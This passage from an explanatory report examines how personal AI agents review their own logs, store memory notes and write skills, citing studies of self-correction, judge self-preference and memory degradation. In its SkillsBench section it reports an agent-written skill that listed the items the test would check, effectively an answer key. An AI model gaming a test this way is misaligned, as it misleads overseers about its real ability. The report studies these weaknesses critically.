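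They also repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. The answers also became less varied, which lowered the chance of finding at least one right answer among many attempts. The argument about closed loops predicts this, although a nightly job edits files rather than weights, so the number of rounds may differ.

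The gap was larger with more capable verifiers and smaller with more capable generators, whose remaining errors were harder to detect. Hermes Agent has an option to give the review to a cheaper model. If that model is weaker, it may therefore write the same notes about obvious corrections but miss more of the failures that nobody pointed out. The developer's comparison of saved notes would not reveal those missed failures.

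### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes itself a note after a failed attempt, is a precursor of the nightly review. Its results depended on how it detected failure. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. The model solved 60% on its own and 68% when it used reflections and wrote and ran its own tests. With reflections but no tests, it solved 52%, because it could not detect when a program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. Both results differ from the model's unaided score by only four problems, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

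When a model tests its own code, the computer runs the tests, but the model supplies the expected results, which may be wrong. In one set of Python problems, 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised the score from 80% to 91%. In another set, 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and Reflexion lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%.

Other Reflexion experiments used signals of very different quality. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer matched the reference answer, which a user would not have ready. In a text-based household game, the agent reflected whenever it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. With this crude rule, and a signal from the game when a task was complete, it completed 130 of 134 tasks. A personal agent's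 software could apply such a rule to its logs with very little computation, but the rule would catch only failures in which the agent repeats itself or takes too many actions. On a simulated shopping site the reflections did not help, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials without improvement.

Huang and colleagues then removed the outside signal. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. GPT-4's score on the maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, because the review prompted it to replace correct answers with other plausible options. When they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's score rose to 89.7%. This prevented the model from changing a correct answer, and because the test was multiple-choice,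 it also gave the model more guesses.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed this literature and found that the bottleneck was feedback. Models could usually fix an answer when given reliable feedback on what was wrong with it. But in general tasks, no study had convincingly shown a model improving its best first answer by prompting itself for criticism. The positive results had relied on answer keys, weak instructions for the first attempt, or tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

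Outside feedback is useful only if the model acts on it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool that tests whether web links work. GPT-5.1 ended with 0.6% dead links, but the smaller GPT-5-nano ended with 7.5% because it kept proposing links that had already failed the test, for up to 14 rounds.

### What has changed since 2023

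Newer models gain more often from reviewing their own answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of review in five models, without outside feedback. The largest gains came on logic formulas, where a model can check a proposed solution line by line. On those problems, review removed about two thirds of the errors on average and never changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On the expert exam questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about one percentage point.

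| Study | Model | Task | First answer correct | Correct after one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Grade-school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logic formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Logic formulas | 97.0% | 100% |
| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Hard reasoning, open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% |
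| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert exam questions | 34.2% | 35.4% |

These tasks all have a definite answer. Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing, summarising or programming, which make up much of a personal agent's work. In a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored slightly lower, although the drop may be due to chance.

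The risk of spoiling good work grows as a model improves. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − a) × R − a × H

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. With R at 30% and H at 5%, a model that starts at 50% gains 12.5 points, and one that starts at 95% loses 3.25. The same arithmetic suggests a danger for a loop that looks for a lesson in every task. An agent that already handles most tasks well has many good habits to spoil and few bad ones to fix.

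Among the 29 open-weight models in Zhang's study, revision lowered accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions in 20 of 28 cases, but on maths problems in only 10 of 28. Some of the gains from revision may not reflect better reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that apparent self-correction in small and mid-sized models came almost entirely from answers that the scoring program could read only the second time.

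### Judging its own work

A model is also more likely to point out a mistake if the mistake appears to be someone else's. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the same statement as a user message, tool output or memory entry. GPT-4o explicitly rejected the error in 40% of cases when the statement appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 90% when it was repeated as a user message. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 53% and 93%. Each setting had only 30 cases, and changing the apparent source did not improve the final answers, because the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the error. But a self-improvement loop that has to record what went wrong needs the model to state the error explicitly.

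*RiddleBench* (2025) had earlier found a similar difference in a reasoning model. QwQ 32B correctly judged 44.1% of the flawed reasoning written by another model and 17.3% of its own. The two sets contained different errors, so some of the difference may come from one set being harder to judge.

Given these results, developers could easily try presenting the log to the reviewing model as a document by an unnamed agent instead of as its own earlier turns. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing in a fresh session for this reason. Hermes Agent's review runs in a separate copy, but it replays the conversation, and a replay that keeps the original labels would still mark the mistakes as the model's own.

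Relabelling may do little about self-preference, the tendency of a model acting as judge to favour its own output. A judge may pick its own answer because that answer really is the best, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how each judge ranked its own answers to medical questions with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the bias, and telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8%.

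The strength of the bias varies by model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own output strongly and GPT-4o only a little. Several of the Qwen models also favoured one another, so a reviewer from a different developer is a safer choice than one from the same family as the base model. These studies compare single answers by several models, while a nightly review usually has one long trajectory and nothing to compare it with. The scores in Song and colleagues' experiments are closer to that case. When their models rated their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

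### Finding the step that caused the failure

After the loop detects that a task failed, it has to find the cause. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step e as the earliest step whose error makes the task fail. A method's step accuracy is P(ê = e), the probability that the step it picks, ê, is the mistake step. Many agentic systems consist of several cooperating agents, so researchers also report how often a method names the right agent. This second figure is meaningless for a personal agent that works alone, since there is only one agent to name.

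Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. The best method identified the agent that caused the failure in 53.5% of cases and the step that caused it in 14.2%. *FALAT* (2026) reached a step accuracy of 46.0% on the dataset's automatically generated systems and 29.1% on its hand-built ones, compared with 37.3% and 17.0% for an earlier method using the same models. Despite this progress, a self-improvement loop with these scores would still attach more than half of its lessons to the wrong step.

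A failure from Who&When that *DeFA* (2026) uses as an example shows why this matters. At step 12, an agent fetches a table that ranks films. A second agent compares two of the rankings at step 16, and the count based on that comparison appears at step 19. The human annotators blamed step 16. The lesson from step 12 would be to find a better table, and the lesson from step 19 would be to check the final count, but neither would correct the comparison.

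In DeFA's method, a language model reads the log and judges whether a correct alternative was possible at each suspect step and whether it would have turned the failure into a success. Its answer is again an opinion, and visible errors can mislead it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models of the R1 family reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of maths problems while a planted error stayed uncorrected in their written reasoning. A reviewer who blames the most obvious error in a log may therefore correct a harmless one.

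A nightly job has a harder task than these benchmarks because it must first work out which runs failed, while the benchmarks include only logs of known failures. If it recognised 70% of the agent's failures and identified the right step in 46% of those, it would correctly diagnose about a third of all failures. The benchmark scores are also somewhat uncertain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that labels for the decisive step are often ambiguous and that choosing the step may take expert knowledge of the task's subject.

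A wrong diagnosis is hard to spot in a saved note because it is worded as confidently as a right one. It becomes apparent when the same failure returns after the loop has saved a lesson about it. To catch it sooner, the software can require each lesson to quote the program output, later event or user correction that supports it, and can mark lessons without such support as guesses. If an action is harmless to repeat, the agent can also test the diagnosis by changing only the suspected step. In the test server example, the copy succeeded after the user supplied port 2222, but the agent had already tried two other repairs, and one of them may also have been necessary. Undoing both repairs and connecting again on port 2222 would show whether either was needed.

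## Turning logs into lasting memory

After the agent draws a lesson from its logs, it has to choose how to store the lesson. In the test server example, it could keep the whole trajectory, with every command and error message, and look it up before the next copy. It could add one line to the memory file saying the test server uses port 2222. Or it could rewrite the file, merging the port into its existing notes about servers and dropping anything that now seems redundant.

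A stored trajectory keeps the evidence, but a year of trajectories will not fit into the model's input. Adding a line to a memory file takes little space and leaves older notes unchanged, but the line omits how the agent learned the fact and when it applies. Rewriting the file keeps it short and can combine several lessons into a general rule, but it can damage notes that were correct. Rewriting is hard to avoid when the file is small. Once Hermes Agent's short memory file is full, for example, each new note has to replace or shorten an old one.

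### Good records can produce bad notes

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied consolidation, which means rewriting many records into fewer, more general notes. The tasks included household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), shopping in a simulated shop (WebShop) and using simulated apps such as email (AppWorld). The researchers also generated a stream of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle combined one of six rules for choosing objects, such as picking the largest, with one of seven changes to make to them, such as recolouring. This let the researchers check whether a note had mixed up two types of puzzle.

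Bad records can produce bad notes, so the experiments used records known to be useful, which either came from problems the model had already solved without memory or included the correct solution. In the clearest test, GPT-5.4 wrote notes from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had solved before, then tried the same puzzles again. It solved 18 when it had written the notes from all 19 solutions at once, but only 10 by the tenth round when it had updated the notes after every puzzle.

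That result overstates the damage. The puzzles were chosen because the model had solved them, and a model that solves a problem once may fail the next time. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with notes written in one pass and 55.8% with notes updated puzzle by puzzle. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, accuracy was 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. This drop of about 17 points is better evidence because neither score was used to choose the puzzles.

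Memory often helped at first and then did harm. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined through the hundredth, sometimes falling below the score without memory. In WebShop, GPT-5.4-mini had a success rate of 0.64 with notes from 8 examples and 0.20 with notes from 128, the same as with no notes.

Newer models also declined. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave four of them full control over their own notes in a coding agent and tested them on 50 puzzles. GPT-5.5 started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68% after 400 updates. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and then to 48%, so its notes were still helping at the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% and ended at 18%. The highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so GPT-5.5's drop of six puzzles from its peak could be chance, though DeepSeek's drop of eleven is less likely to be.

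The length of the memory alone does not explain these losses. Padding the model's input with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than four points.

### How rewriting damages notes

The same records produced better or worse notes depending on how the model received them. On ALFWorld, notes updated batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than notes written from all the records in one pass. Notes were also better when the model consolidated each kind of task separately, and they deteriorated faster when a batch mixed several kinds. A personal agent's records for a single day are mixed in this way, and might cover an invoice, a hotel booking and a broken script.

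Consolidating more examples at a time improved accuracy on the grid puzzles. After 400 steps, accuracy was 43.2% when GPT-5.4 consolidated one example at a time and 59.0% when it consolidated 32. This suggests that a personal agent might do better to consolidate weekly than nightly, although a week of errands is more varied than six types of puzzle.

Good notes can get worse when a weaker model edits them. GPT-5.4 wrote notes for ALFWorld, and GPT-5-nano continued to update them from the same records. Scores fell for all three models that used the notes. Users who give Hermes Agent's review to a cheaper model take a similar risk, because that model also edits what the stronger one wrote.

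Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify three ways notes go wrong, one of which is grouping experiences that do not belong together. When GPT-5.4 could choose what to keep, it needed 568 examples before its store covered all six puzzle types. It often merged different types into one rule when it had to write general notes after every eight examples.

Notes also lose the conditions under which they apply. In some ALFWorld tasks, the agent has to put an object somewhere, and in others it has to clean the object first. A general lesson about moving objects, learned from the first kind of task, misled the agent on the second. The researchers also compared notes built up over 15 ScienceWorld tasks with notes written from scratch for each task. A language model judge flagged overgeneral entries about five times as often in the accumulated notes, and worthless entries about twenty times as often. One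 ScienceWorld note recommended holding a lighter to a marshmallow if the agent could not boil it.

The third problem is overfitting, which happens when the records are too alike. After repeated updates on one type of puzzle, the model still solved the puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations. Similarly, an agent that has filed the same report for one client every Friday could save that client's quirks as general rules for all reports.

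To find out which part of an update causes the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change as it processed puzzles one at a time.

| What the model did at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but never edited one | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
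| Kept the correct solutions as code, with no notes | 76.6% |

Without any memory, the model scored 38.6%, so even the rewritten notes helped a little here. Forbidding rewriting while old notes stayed in view raised accuracy by only 6.8 points, about as much as scores typically varied between repeated runs, although Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. Letting the model delete notes, or hiding the old ones from it, helped more. Hiding them is impractical because the model then cannot avoid duplicates. In a version with eight puzzles per update, it wrote nearly five times as many entries and eventually exceeded its input limit. Letting the model add and delete whole entries, but not edit them, is therefore the most promising of these rules for a personal agent.

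Keeping the solutions may help partly because the agent can copy their code. Solutions recorded in ordinary language scored 70.4%, about the same as isolated notes. The gap was wider on ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4-mini completed 91% of tasks with condensed records of individual attempts, compared with 57% to 75% with three lesson-writing methods and 52% without memory. Results on AppWorld were mixed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did better there with one of the lesson-writing methods than with any selection of records.

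### Context collapse and itemised notes

The lesson-writing method that did best with Haiku was designed to prevent a more sudden loss. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) watched a model rewrite its entire memory after each AppWorld task. After 60 steps, the memory had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no adaptation. They call this context collapse. This is a single case, but any loop in which a model has to reproduce a whole file can lose the file's contents in the same way.

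The proposed remedy, ACE, stores the memory as a list of separate items. Each item has an identifier, short content such as a strategy or a common mistake, and two counters for how often the model marked it helpful or harmful. The model attempts the task under one prompt, draws lessons from the attempt under a second, and turns those lessons into a few new or changed items under a third. Ordinary code then merges these items into the list and removes near-duplicates. Because the model never has to reproduce the rest of the memory, it cannot lose that content by summarising it too heavily.

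ACE's results depended on the feedback it received. In the table, "beforehand" means the method built its memory on training tasks before the test, and "during the test" means it updated its memory after each test question. All scores are for the model DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Task | No adaptation | ACE with correct answers | ACE without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, beforehand | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
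| Financial calculations, beforehand | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| Financial calculations, during the test | 67.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| Financial labelling, beforehand | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% |
| Financial labelling, during the test | 70.7% | 76.7% | 67.3% |

In AppWorld, the software reports whether the agent's code ran, and ACE did almost as well without the correct answers as with them. In the labelling task, the model assigns terms in company filings to one of 139 types and gets no error message if it picks the wrong one. Without correct answers, the memory gave almost no benefit on this task when built beforehand and made results worse when updated during the test. A personal agent does both kinds of task. It has better evidence for its notes on failed scripts than for its notes on which expense category the accountant would have chosen.

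A longer test showed that itemised edits do not stop a gradual decline. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran ACE on AppWorld for 400 steps, its score ended 50 points below its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points below with Claude Sonnet 5. Itemised edits prevent one bad rewrite from erasing the whole memory, but each new item can still be wrong.

ACE's long lists cost less than their length suggests, because AI companies charge less for input text that the model has recently processed. In one of Zhang, Hu and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.1, this discount reduced the input cost by 82.6%, which makes saving money a weaker reason to compress memory.

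### When the records contain mistakes

Most of the evidence for keeping raw records comes from experiments with good records. A personal agent's records also include its mistakes, which it may copy. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new request closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, whether or not that output was right. If the agent copies a wrong output and stores the result, it will have two wrong examples to find next time.

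Xiong and colleagues tested how the choice of stored examples affects agents based on GPT-4o-mini. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. With a fixed set of 100 examples, it answered 16.9% of the questions correctly. When it stored every attempt, it accumulated more than 2,400 examples but answered only 13.0% correctly. It scored 31.4% when it kept only attempts that a language model approved, and 38.9% when it kept only those that matched the known answers.

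The model's approval was less reliable for an agent that plans a car's path. That agent succeeded in 40.5% of cases with a fixed set of examples and 37.0% with examples approved by a model, so learning from those examples lowered its success rate. With examples checked against the correct paths, it succeeded in 50.9%. An unreviewed personal agent usually has only a model's approval to rely on, except when the user or a program points out an error.

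Errors can also pass from notes into logs and back. Suppose the agent wrongly notes that the accountant wants expense totals in US dollars. It converts the next report, and the user doesn't notice. The log now shows the agent converting expenses to dollars with no objection from the user, and a later cycle can derive the same rule from it even if the user has deleted the original note. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction and reports associations between older and newer notes that fit this explanation, though associations alone do not prove it.

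They also compared ways of storing experience, using three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents succeeded in 53.5% of tasks with records alone, 49.0% with notes alone and 49.3% with both. Agents without memory succeeded in 40.6%. Keeping both was therefore worse on average than keeping only records, although it gave the best result for one model on ScienceWorld.

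Wang and colleagues' Anti-Persistence design had the highest average, 59.9%. It stores only records and their outcomes. For each new task, it finds similar records and either uses them directly or has the model write temporary guidance from them. The guidance may be a pattern to imitate, a plan, or a warning based on a failure. The software chooses among these options based on what worked on similar tasks, penalizing extra model calls, and deletes the guidance afterwards. This prevents a false rule from remaining in a notes file, though it can still return through the records. The method also depends on knowing which tasks succeeded, which a personal agent often has to guess.

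An agent loop can improve how it remembers, at least when known answers are available to guide the edits. In *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly revised the instructions that tell an agent what to remember and how to record it. The researchers scored the resulting memories on questions with known answers and returned to the best earlier version when an edit lowered the score. Agents with the revised instructions outperformed several existing memory systems on long conversations and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

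### OpenClaw's promotion score

Each night OpenClaw scores the candidate lines from its daily notes as

score = 0.30R + 0.24F + 0.15Q + 0.15T + 0.10C + 0.06K

Each component runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the false line about US dollars is in a daily note, and the agent finds it whenever the user asks about travel costs, the monthly report or her tax return. The line could then score as follows.

| Component | What it measures | Value | Contribution |
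|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (R) | How well the note matched the searches that found it | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| Frequency (F) | How many signals, such as recalls, it has collected | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Query diversity (Q) | How many different searches found it | 0.8 | 0.120 |
| Recency (T) | How fresh it is | 1.0 | 0.150 |
| Consolidation (C) | How strongly it recurs over several days | 0.7 | 0.070 |
| Conceptual richness (K) | How densely it is tagged with concepts | 0.5 | 0.030 |
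| Total | | | 0.856 |

According to OpenClaw, the current threshold is 0.75, and a candidate also needs at least three recalls from at least three different searches. The false note qualifies easily. It would also have passed the older default of 0.8 given in the unofficial *OpenClaw Dreaming Guide 2026*. Notes that came up in the earlier phases of the night get a small boost, which can only raise the total.

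All six components measure the note's use, age or wording, and none measures whether it is true. It is reasonable to reward use, because space is limited and a note that never comes up doesn't help. Frequent use also gives the user more chances to spot a mistake. But a correction does not lower the false note's score. If the user explains on Thursday that the accountant wants euros, the new line starts with few recalls. It scores 0.538 if relevance is 0.9, frequency and query diversity are each 0.2, recency is 1.0, consolidation is 0.1 and richness is 0.5. That night the false note can enter long-term memory without its correction, unless the agent has already edited the file during the conversation. The model that approves promotions might detect a contradiction, but the correction would not be among the candidates it receives.

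ACE counts how often each note is marked helpful or harmful, which comes closer to measuring the note's quality, although the model does the marking. OpenClaw could get a more independent signal by lowering a note's score when a user corrects the agent after it uses that note.

### What the safeguards prevent

OpenClaw's rules for writing the file address several of the problems that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found. Code assembles the text from extracts of the daily notes and leaves unrelated entries unchanged, so the wording is unlikely to degrade a little every night. But each extract is limited to about 160 tokens, so it can still omit a condition stated elsewhere in the note.

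Each promoted entry must also cite the file and lines it came from, so the user can read the surrounding text. But the source is a daily note, which the agent may have written itself. For the line about dollars, the citation would lead to the same false statement, perhaps with no sign of where the agent got it. A citation to the user's own message or to a program's output would be better evidence.

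OpenClaw rejects any rewrite that removes more than 25% of the existing entries. That would normally block a context collapse like the one Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw, which removed more than 99% of the text at once. Losses can still add up over several nights because the limit applies to each rewrite separately. If every rewrite removed as many entries as the rule allows and added none, only 7 of 100 would remain after ten nights. The limit also counts all entries equally. In a file of 40 entries, the loop could drop a rule about asking before sending money and remove only 2.5% of the total.

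Removing recalled notes from transcripts stops the agent from learning the same text twice, but recalling a note still raises its frequency score. The agent can also restate the note in its own words, for example by telling the user that it has converted the total to dollars, as the accountant prefers. OpenClaw accepts material derived from the agent's side of a conversation, and the filter for untrusted sources would not catch the restatement because no outsider wrote it. Wang and colleagues describe this process, in which an error in the notes shapes the agent's behaviour and returns as a new note.

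### How a user would notice faulty memory

A sudden collapse is easy to detect because the file shrinks. Software can compare the file's size before and after each cycle and warn the user about a large drop. Gradual damage leaves a file of normal length with plausible entries, so the signs are mostly in the agent's behaviour. The agent may repeat a mistake the user has already corrected, apply one client's rule to another, or start to fail at a routine task it used to handle well.

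A user can spot some suspicious entries by reading them. A rule with words like "always" but no stated conditions may have lost them in a rewrite, and if two entries contradict each other, at least one is wrong or out of date. OpenClaw also records how many entries it added, merged and replaced each night. Its preview command lists the candidates for promotion without writing anything, and another command breaks down a candidate's score. For the note about dollars, the breakdown would show that the note was popular, but the user would have to recognise that it was false.

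The most direct test is to run familiar tasks with and without the memory file. If the agent does better without it, the memory is harmful overall. If only one kind of task has got worse, the user can remove the related entries one at a time. Zhang, Lin and colleagues did this with notes for the simulated shop. One saved routine kept sending the agent to the next page of results instead of the purchase button, and deleting it raised the success rate.

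Running the tasks a third time, with a few relevant past records in place of the notes, helps locate the fault. If the records work better than the notes, the agent probably lost something when it wrote the notes. If both produce the same mistake, the mistake may come from the records, in which case rewriting the notes will not remove it. Deleting the conversation where the error began may not remove it either. The OpenClaw project has a command that removes memories derived from a chosen session, but warns that the command cannot reliably trace paraphrases and leaves them in place.

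Users who can't find the bad entry can still reduce its influence. Zhang, Lin and colleagues automatically improved the prompt for a model with badly degraded notes, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The improved prompt told the model to treat the notes as tentative hints and ignore them when they conflicted with its own reasoning. That advice suits notes about general strategies better than notes about personal facts, because the model can't work out on its own which currency the accountant wants.

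## Writing its own skills and tools

A self-update loop can write skills as well as memory notes. To write a skill, the agent has to work out which steps made a task succeed and turn the details of that task into general instructions. It also has to write a description that will lead it to load the skill for the right tasks months later.

### From a finished task to a skill

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolver*, spell out one way to do this. An agent attempts a practice task four times, each time following a different written plan, and the task's test program scores every attempt. A language model then compares the attempts:

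Δ = φ(τ⁺) \ φ(τ⁻)

Here τ⁺ stands for the successful trajectories, τ⁻ for the failed ones, and φ for the relevant features that the model finds in them. The backslash removes from the first list any features that also appear in the second. Suppose the task is to total travel receipts in several currencies. Two attempts use the exchange rate on the date of each receipt and succeed, and two use today's rate and fail. All four open the receipts with the same software, so that feature is removed, and the rule about using the rate on each receipt's date goes into the skill.

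After an ordinary chat, a personal agent has only one trajectory to learn from, so it can't tell which of the software, the exchange rate and the order of the steps contributed to the success.

SkillEvolver next gives the draft to new agents that see only the skill and the practice task, and patches the draft where those agents go wrong. This exposes instructions that make sense only to the agent that wrote them. A separate auditing session rejects drafts that an agent could easily overlook or that contain values copied from the practice task.

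A skill can gain a tool in the same way. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. With a skill that held only general advice, the agent failed every test attempt. In a practice run, it exported all 60 individual parts correctly, but a file that combined several parts was wrong because the agent had used positions relative to a group of parts instead of the whole scene. The optimiser added an export script to the skill, wrote down the rule about positions, and changed the description to name the files the skill produces. With the new skill, the agent passed all five test attempts.

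The new description mattered because a correct script is useless if the agent never opens the skill that contains it.

### When a correct skill does harm

A skill that converts every amount to euros helps with the monthly expense report but puts the wrong currency on a Swiss tax form, which requires francs. The skill's instructions are correct, but they don't state when they apply.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found milder versions of this problem in skills written by people. The current version of the benchmark has 87 tasks, including spreadsheet work, flood forecasting and software repair, and a test program decides whether each attempt passes. Across 18 combinations of agent software and model, human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but they lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks. Some of these skills prescribed a heavy method where a simple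 one would have worked, and others replaced a better approach the model would have taken on its own. In a few cases, the skill sent the agent to specialist software that it couldn't debug.

Each task had 54 attempts with skills and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, is a difference of four attempts and could be chance. But Li and colleagues tested each skill only on the task it came with, where it is least likely to do harm. A personal agent chooses from its whole collection and can load a skill for a task that the skill's writer never considered.

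One way to repair a skill is to keep its procedure and narrow when it applies. *You Live More Than Once* (2026) describes HiSME, a system that revises skills using task results. One skill covered how to confirm an order on a trading service, and HiSME limited it to the moment just before the agent places an order. The system also learned to treat rules triggered by surface words such as "urgent" as unreliable. A personal agent could similarly specify that the expense skill applies to reports for the accountant, which is safer than rewriting the conversion steps.

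### Skills written before the first attempt

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. They gave one session the task and Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills, but told it not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task using whatever the first had written.

| Skills supplied | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
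|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Self-written | 34.9% (−8.1 points) | 35.5% (−11.3) | 24.5% (−11.5) |
| Human-curated | 61.2% (+18.2) | 66.5% (+19.7) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

In the benchmark's first version, from February 2026, the average loss was only 1.3 points. That experiment used older models and had each agent write down useful procedures just before solving the task, so the larger losses don't show that models have become worse at writing skills.

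Li and colleagues read some of the logs to find out what went wrong. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the new skills. Unread skills explain the lack of gain but not a loss of 11 points, because an agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as it did without them. Missing runs could explain at most about three points of Gemini CLI's loss and one of Codex's. In Claude Code, the sessions for writing skills and solving tasks shared a workspace, and on one task, writing the skills used up the run before the solver produced anything.

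Some of the skills that agents did read were wrong. For a task that calculates the mass of a scanned object, one skill listed the scan's coordinates as millimetres and included a script that converted them on that basis. Both solvers ran the script without questioning it, and their answers were out by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so they were partly to blame. An assumption is harder to notice in a script because the agent can run it without reading the reasoning behind it. A script that gives the right answer may still be insecure. The clearest success among the self-written skills was also misleading, because that skill listed the faulty components and the items the test would check, which made it an answer key for one task.

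The comparison with human-curated skills probably exaggerates the human advantage. Contributors had to show that their tasks were much easier with the supplied skills, and reviewers rejected the rest. These skills averaged 10.1 on the benchmark's 12-point quality scale, while publicly available skills averaged 6.2.

A more important limit of SkillsBench is that the agents wrote their skills before trying the tasks. They could use what the model already knew and what it could see in the workspace, but they had no error messages, failed attempts or corrections to learn from. A nightly review, by contrast, starts with a finished task. SkillsBench is therefore good evidence against asking a model to write skills for tasks it has never tried, but weak evidence about learning from experience.

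### Skills improved through practice

Skill∞, published in October 2026, lets an agent practise first. Tao and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna in Codex on 83 SkillsBench tasks and averaged five attempts at each.

| Source of the skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Agent, before attempting the task | 42.9% |
| No skill | 45.5% |
| Skill-creator | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Skill∞, with its original instructions | 55.9% |
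| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞, with its improved instructions | 60.7% |

Again, skills written before any attempt at the tasks did slightly worse than no skill. Skills revised after practice did much better, but the optimiser that revised them had help that few personal agents get. It could read the practice attempts, their scores, and the test programs and reference solutions for the practice tasks. For the monthly expense report, the equivalent would be a finished report to compare with and a program that checks every figure.

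The test tasks were held out, but they were close variants of the practice tasks. In SkillEvolver's dataset, which Skill∞ also uses, each task has different versions, and an agent practises on one and is tested on another. A good result shows that a skill carries over from, say, the March expense report to the April one, which is useful, but not that it helps with invoices. Skill∞ also chooses among its draft skills partly by their scores on validation tasks. Tao and colleagues do not explain how those tasks relate to the test tasks, and any overlap would favour drafts that happened to suit the test. They also count any positive score as a pass, which could include partly finished work. This rule applied to every method, so it affects the methods' scores more than their ranking.

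Skill∞ gained 15.2 points over no skill, and 10.4 of them came with its original instructions. Under those instructions, the optimising agent diagnoses a failed attempt, drafts one or two revisions, tests them, sends each to an independent reviewer and chooses one. Tao and colleagues did not test these steps separately, so the reviewer's contribution, for example, is unknown. On a subset of tasks, trying more revisions raised the pass rate from 47.5% with one draft to 82.5% with eight, compared with 12.5% without a skill. However, the subset contained only tasks on which the method had already worked well.

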